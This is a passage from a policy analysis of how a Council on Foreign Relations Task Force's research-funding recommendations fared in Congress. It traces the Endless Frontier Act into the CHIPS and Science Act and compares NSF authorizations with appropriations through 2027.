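An appendix to the interim report lists more than a hundred organizations that briefed NSCAI's staff between March and October 2019. CFR is not on the list, which does include the Brookings Institution, the Heritage Foundation, several other think tanks, MIT (where Reif worked) and McKinsey (where James Manyika worked). We can infer very little from CFR's absence, because the commission described the list as incomplete and its staff clearly didn't need a briefing to read and cite the Task Force report.

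The Endless Frontier Act opens with five findings, printed in the Congressional Record, that name no report. They state, for example, that the United States ranks ninth in the world in total research and development and twelfth in publicly financed research, but give no source for either ranking. The drafters must have taken these figures from somewhere, so the omission of the Task Force is almost no evidence that they had not read its report.

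There may be more citations in NSCAI's final report, committee reports and hearings, or papers by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. A statement by Schumer, Young or one of their aides that the $100 billion came from the Task Force would be much stronger evidence of influence than any number of passing references. If CFR itself claimed credit, that claim should be treated with the same caution as MIT's.

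## What Congress enacted and paid for

The Endless Frontier Act was heavily revised and became part of the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. That law authorized larger science budgets, as the Task Force had proposed, and also funded semiconductor factories, which were not among the Task Force's proposals. But from fiscal year 2023 to 2026 Congress appropriated only about 59 percent of what it had authorized for the NSF. Federal research spending is now a slightly smaller share of GDP than when the Task Force asked Congress to raise it to 1.1 percent.

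### How the $100 billion shrank

In February 2021 Schumer, who had just become Senate majority leader, told committees to prepare a package of bills on competition with China. Ambrose reported in *Senate Aiming to Pass Endless Frontier Act and Chip Funding This Spring* (2021) that the Endless Frontier Act would be the package's "centerpiece".

The bill already had critics. Arden Bement, a former NSF director, thought such money should go through agencies that already had a mandate to support particular technologies. Patrick Windham, a former Senate staff member, and two science policy scholars argued that universities were poorly equipped to lead large engineering projects and suggested a smaller pilot. Their objection applies equally to the Task Force's university program. Rafael Reif, who headed MIT and served on the Task Force, replied that small experiments were unlikely to "prevent the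 next 5G debacle".

The House Science Committee introduced a rival bill in March, the NSF for the Future Act. It would have roughly doubled the NSF's budget over five years and added a directorate for "societal challenges" such as climate change, cybersecurity and inequality. That directorate's budget would have started at $1 billion a year and grown to $5 billion, whereas the one Schumer and Young proposed would have reached $35 billion. *Science Committee Makes Counterproposal to Endless Frontier Act* (Ambrose, 2021) reports that committee staff credited Schumer with starting the conversation but considered the funding targets unrealistic. They also thought the Senate bill put too much weight on technology and on China. Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, had a separate bill to double the budgets of several science agencies over ten years. Both parties in the House were ready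 to authorize a doubling, so the NSF would probably have won a larger authorization whatever happened to the Senate bill.

In the Senate, the main objections were about who would get the money. Ambrose (*Senators Pump Brakes on Endless Frontier Act*, 2021) described an April hearing of the Commerce Committee at which Roger Wicker, its senior Republican, complained that six states had received nearly half of federal research dollars over twenty years. Wicker refused to advance a bill that ignored the disparity. John Thune asked how the bill would use other agencies' research, particularly the Energy Department's. Ben Ray Luján and Joe Manchin also wanted a larger role for that department, and John Barrasso warned of a "wasteful rivalry" between it and the NSF.

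Schumer and Young reintroduced the bill on 20 April with twelve cosponsors. On 12 May the Senate Commerce Committee approved it by 24 votes to 4, after adding more than 100 amendments, including a ban on selling shark fins. The amended bill authorized roughly $120 billion over five years, but only $29 billion of that was for the technology directorate, according to the committee's summary, *The Endless Frontier Act* (2021). Another $52 billion would go to the NSF's existing work, $16.9 billion to the Energy Department and just over $10 billion to space programs.

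Hammond (2021), in *How Congress Ruined the Endless Frontier Act*, blamed the cuts on senators trading favors and on lobbying by the NSF. Hammond worked at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and had supported the original design. By Hammond's count, most of the NSF's $52 billion replaced its existing budget, and only $4.35 billion of the directorate's $29 billion was reserved for its core research. The rest would pay for scholarships, test beds, technology transfer and innovation centers.

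Hammond claims, less convincingly, that an amendment by Luján, whose state of New Mexico has two large nuclear weapons laboratories, moved "the bulk" of the bill's budget to the Energy Department's laboratories. The department's $16.9 billion was about a sixth of the original $100 billion. The senators' motives were also not purely local. The NSF's annual budget was only $8.5 billion, and they could reasonably doubt that the agency could absorb several times as much within four years.

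The Senate passed the enlarged package in June 2021 as the United States Innovation and Competition Act, by 68 votes to 32. The House passed its own version, the America COMPETES Act, in February 2022. After months of negotiation, congressional leaders dropped most of the trade and foreign policy provisions and kept the semiconductor money and the science authorizations. President Biden signed the result, the CHIPS and Science Act, on 9 August 2022.

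| Version | Technology directorate | Rest of the NSF | Regional hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Frontier Act, May 2020 | $100 billion | No new budget | $10 billion |
| NSF for the Future Act, March 2021 | $1 billion a year, rising to $5 billion | Growth to roughly double the agency's total | None |
| Senate committee, May 2021 | $29 billion | $52 billion | $8 billion |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | $16.3 billion | $64.7 billion | $10 billion |

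The committee's bill and the final law both authorized about $81 billion for the NSF over five years, but the directorate's part fell by almost half. The directorate's authorization peaked at $4.1 billion in fiscal year 2027, less than even the House committee had once proposed. Some accounts put the directorate's total in the final law at $20 billion, probably because they include $4 billion that Congress authorized separately for scholarships and fellowships in key technologies.

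The hubs fared better, most likely because they addressed Wicker's complaint about geography. But the $100 billion, the bill's closest link to the Task Force report, had already been cut from the directorate's budget fifteen months before the law passed.

### The semiconductor subsidies

The Task Force discussed semiconductors mainly as history. Between 1978 and 1986, the US share of the market for a common type of memory chip fell from 70 to 20 percent, while Japan's rose to 75 percent. CFR's *Restore Federal Funding for Research and Development*, the report's chapter on research funding, describes how American companies and the government responded. In 1982 they founded a consortium for basic research, and in 1987 the industry's trade association founded a second, Sematech, to solve manufacturing problems its members shared. DARPA gave Sematech $500 million over five years.

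The Task Force used this to argue for government-led research. It wanted DARPA, the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to fund early research on chips for AI. It also called for "greater incentives for R&D and domestic manufacturing" in technologies critical to national security, but this line comes from a passage on 5G telecommunications equipment. The recommendation is compatible with the later subsidies but lacks the detail needed to draft them, since the Task Force did not say which factories should receive incentives, how much they should get or who would pay.

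The subsidies came from bills that members of Congress introduced in June 2020. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner sponsored the CHIPS for America Act, and Representatives Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui led the House version. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which had founded Sematech, lobbied for the bill. Schumer and Tom Cotton sponsored a similar bill, the American Foundries Act. Congress wrote the subsidy program into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto.

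That act authorized the subsidies but did not fund them. A worldwide chip shortage then closed car factories across the United States. In February 2021, fifteen senators pressed Biden to help fund the program. Cornyn argued that China was building 17 chip factories while the United States had one, in Arizona, in the early stages of construction. Ambrose reported that Biden put the immediate need at $37 billion. The subsidies had strong support for reasons unrelated to the Task Force, since an industry was asking for money, car plants were idle in many states, and the program was already authorized.

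NSCAI's recommendations on chips were much more specific than the Task Force's. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners urged the government to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to maintain several domestic sources of cutting-edge manufacturing. They also recommended a 40 percent refundable tax credit for investment in chip factories. Congress had authorized the subsidies two months earlier, so the report could only have helped to secure the money or shape the details.

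The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and created a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories. Because the appropriation was in the law, the industry did not have to ask Congress for the money each year. The NSF received a small part of it for training semiconductor workers, including $50 million in the current year. The agency depended on later appropriations for almost everything else Congress had authorized for it.

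### What the NSF received

The table compares the money Congress authorized with the money it later appropriated, in billions of dollars. The authorizations come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) and the appropriations from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Congress does not normally set the directorate's budget in its spending laws, so the last column shows what the NSF planned to give the directorate.

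| Fiscal year | NSF authorized | NSF appropriated | Directorate authorized | Directorate budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 2027 | 18.9 | Undecided | 4.1 | Undecided |

Over the first four years, the directorate received about a quarter of its authorized money. The NSF as a whole received a larger share, but its appropriation fell every year after 2023 while its authorization kept rising. The 2025 figure excludes $234 million in emergency funding for research facilities, which Congress provided and President Trump canceled.

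Congress had authorized increases for the NSF before without fully funding them. In 2002 it authorized the agency's budget to grow to $9.8 billion by 2007, but it appropriated only $5.9 billion for that year. Congress also underfunded two later laws, passed in 2007 and 2010. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, mentioned both at the April 2021 hearing and asked what would persuade the appropriators to pay this time. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) calculates that the agency's 2026 appropriation buys almost exactly what its 2006 appropriation did. Widder has spent a career arguing for NSF funding, but the Congressional Research Service also found almost no real growth between 2003 and 2025.

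The Task Force had anticipated the problem, writing that predictable funding for basic research mattered as much as the total and that research budgets needed protection from political instability. It did not propose how to protect them, such as by appropriating several years of funding in a single law, as Congress later did for chips.

The Trump administration has tried to cut the agency much further. It requested $3.9 billion for 2026, a 57 percent cut, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. For 2027 it requested $3.96 billion for the agency's regular budget, including $350 million for the directorate. The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion in May, 32 to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that Senate appropriators published a draft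 on 12 November that modestly increases funding to $8.8 billion. Congress has until 11 December to agree on 2027 funding or extend current funding. Even the Senate's figure is less than half of the authorized $18.9 billion.

An appropriation no longer guarantees that an agency will spend the money as Congress intended. Over the past year, the NSF withheld $1.4 billion meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

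The technology directorate has nonetheless grown at the expense of the rest of the agency. The NSF set it up in March 2022, five months before the law passed, largely by moving existing programs into it. Congress gave the NSF's research account the same amount in 2026 as in 2024, but the directorate's budget rose by 46 percent while the six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, as Widder (2026) shows in *IMHO*. About a third of that money went to the technology directorate, and most of the rest went to administration, polar research and programs that cut across the agency.

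In some ways the directorate now resembles the one in the original bill. Its new X-Labs program will give teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts tied to milestones, which is closer to DARPA's methods than to ordinary NSF grants. But the Task Force and the senators had both wanted new money on top of existing research funding, largely for colleges and universities, which received $6.6 billion from the entire NSF in 2021. In 2025 the law required the directorate to give 41 percent of its budget to small businesses.

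Congress has funded even less of the regional hubs program. The 2022 law authorized $10 billion over five years for the Commerce Department to support the hubs, an average of $2 billion a year. The first appropriation, for fiscal year 2023, was $500 million, and later additions left the program far short of its authorization. The Senate's 2027 draft has $357.8 million for all of the department's economic development assistance, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Even if the hubs received all of that money, it would be less than a fifth of their average annual authorization.

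The NSF also runs a smaller program of its own, the Regional Innovation Engines. The agency put $135 million into the first nine engines over two years, and reports that companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments have committed more than $1.5 billion in matching funds.

### The 1.1 percent target

The Congressional Research Service estimates that federal funding for research and development was about $192.2 billion in fiscal year 2025. That is about 0.63 percent of GDP, which was a little over $30 trillion, compared with the Task Force's starting figure of 0.7 percent. The estimate includes buildings and equipment, so the share for research alone is lower. Reaching 1.1 percent would take about $140 billion more a year. The Task Force had estimated the gap at $84 billion in 2018 dollars.

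Part of the decline came before the CHIPS and Science Act. Daniel Reed, a former chair of the board that oversees the NSF, told a House subcommittee that federally funded research had grown less than half as fast as GDP between 2011 and 2021 and had fallen below 0.7 percent of GDP. But the law has not reversed the trend. Of the five largest research agencies, only the Defense Department (up 3 percent) and the National Institutes of Health (up 1 percent) received more research money for 2026 than for the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

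Fully funding the NSF would have done little to meet the Task Force's main target. The gap between the agency's authorization and its appropriation in 2026 was $9.1 billion, or about 0.03 percent of GDP. Meeting the target would also have required large funding increases at the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies, and Congress never authorized increases on that scale.

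### What became of each recommendation

| Task Force recommendation | Fate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives for domestic manufacturing | Enacted and funded for semiconductors | $39 billion in incentives, plus a tax credit |
| Federal research at 1.1 percent of GDP | Authorized in small part, then underfunded | About 0.63 percent in 2025 |
| Up to $20 billion a year for universities | Authorized at a much lower level, then underfunded | About $0.9 billion for the NSF's technology directorate |
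| 25,000 scholarships and 5,000 fellowships under a new education act | No new act; other awards authorized but underfunded | Main NSF fellowship program cut by a third |
| Green cards for STEM graduates | Dropped | In the House bill of 2022, but not in the law |
| U.S. Digital Service Academy | Never taken up in the 2022 law | No academy |
| Technology alliance | Never taken up as a single alliance | Several smaller partnerships |

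The only recommendation in the table that Congress both enacted and funded is also the vaguest.

Student support has recently fallen, although the Task Force wanted it to rise. The 2022 law authorized $530 million for the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program in 2026. Congress provided $285 million, down from $433 million the year before, and the administration has requested $246.5 million for 2027, according to CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

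Advocates are still asking for the new education act. *Testimony of Daniel A. Reed* (2024) proposed a "National Defense Education Act 2.0" with much of its focus on school science teachers. In February 2025, a panel of more than 70 scientists, executives, university leaders and former officials also called for a new act, and for green cards set aside for scientists and engineers in certain fields (Axios, 2025).

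The green card proposal came closest to becoming law in February 2022, when the House passed the America COMPETES Act. The bill would have exempted foreigners with STEM doctorates, and some with master's degrees, from the annual limits on green cards. Negotiators left the exemption out of the final law. Including it would have started a dispute over immigration in a bill that needed Republican votes in the Senate.

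The proposed digital academy did not advance in Congress beyond NSCAI's recommendation. The Senate Commerce Committee did add an AI Scholarship for Service Act to its 2021 bill. The act would have paid for students' degrees at existing universities in return for government work. The NSF already runs a similar program for cybersecurity, called CyberCorps. It received $60 million of its authorized $84 million in 2026, and the administration wants to cut it to $21.7 million. Such scholarships could meet part of the need the Task Force identified without the cost of building a new institution, which may be one reason the academy found so little support.

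The technology alliance depended less on Congress than on the State and Treasury Departments. Schumer listed investment in alliances among the goals of the 2021 package, and the CHIPS and Science Act included $500 million for work with foreign governments on secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains. The Biden administration worked with other governments on technology through several separate groups, including a trade and technology council with the European Union and a working group with Australia, India and Japan. This was closer to NSCAI's "coalition of coalitions" than to the Task Force's single alliance.
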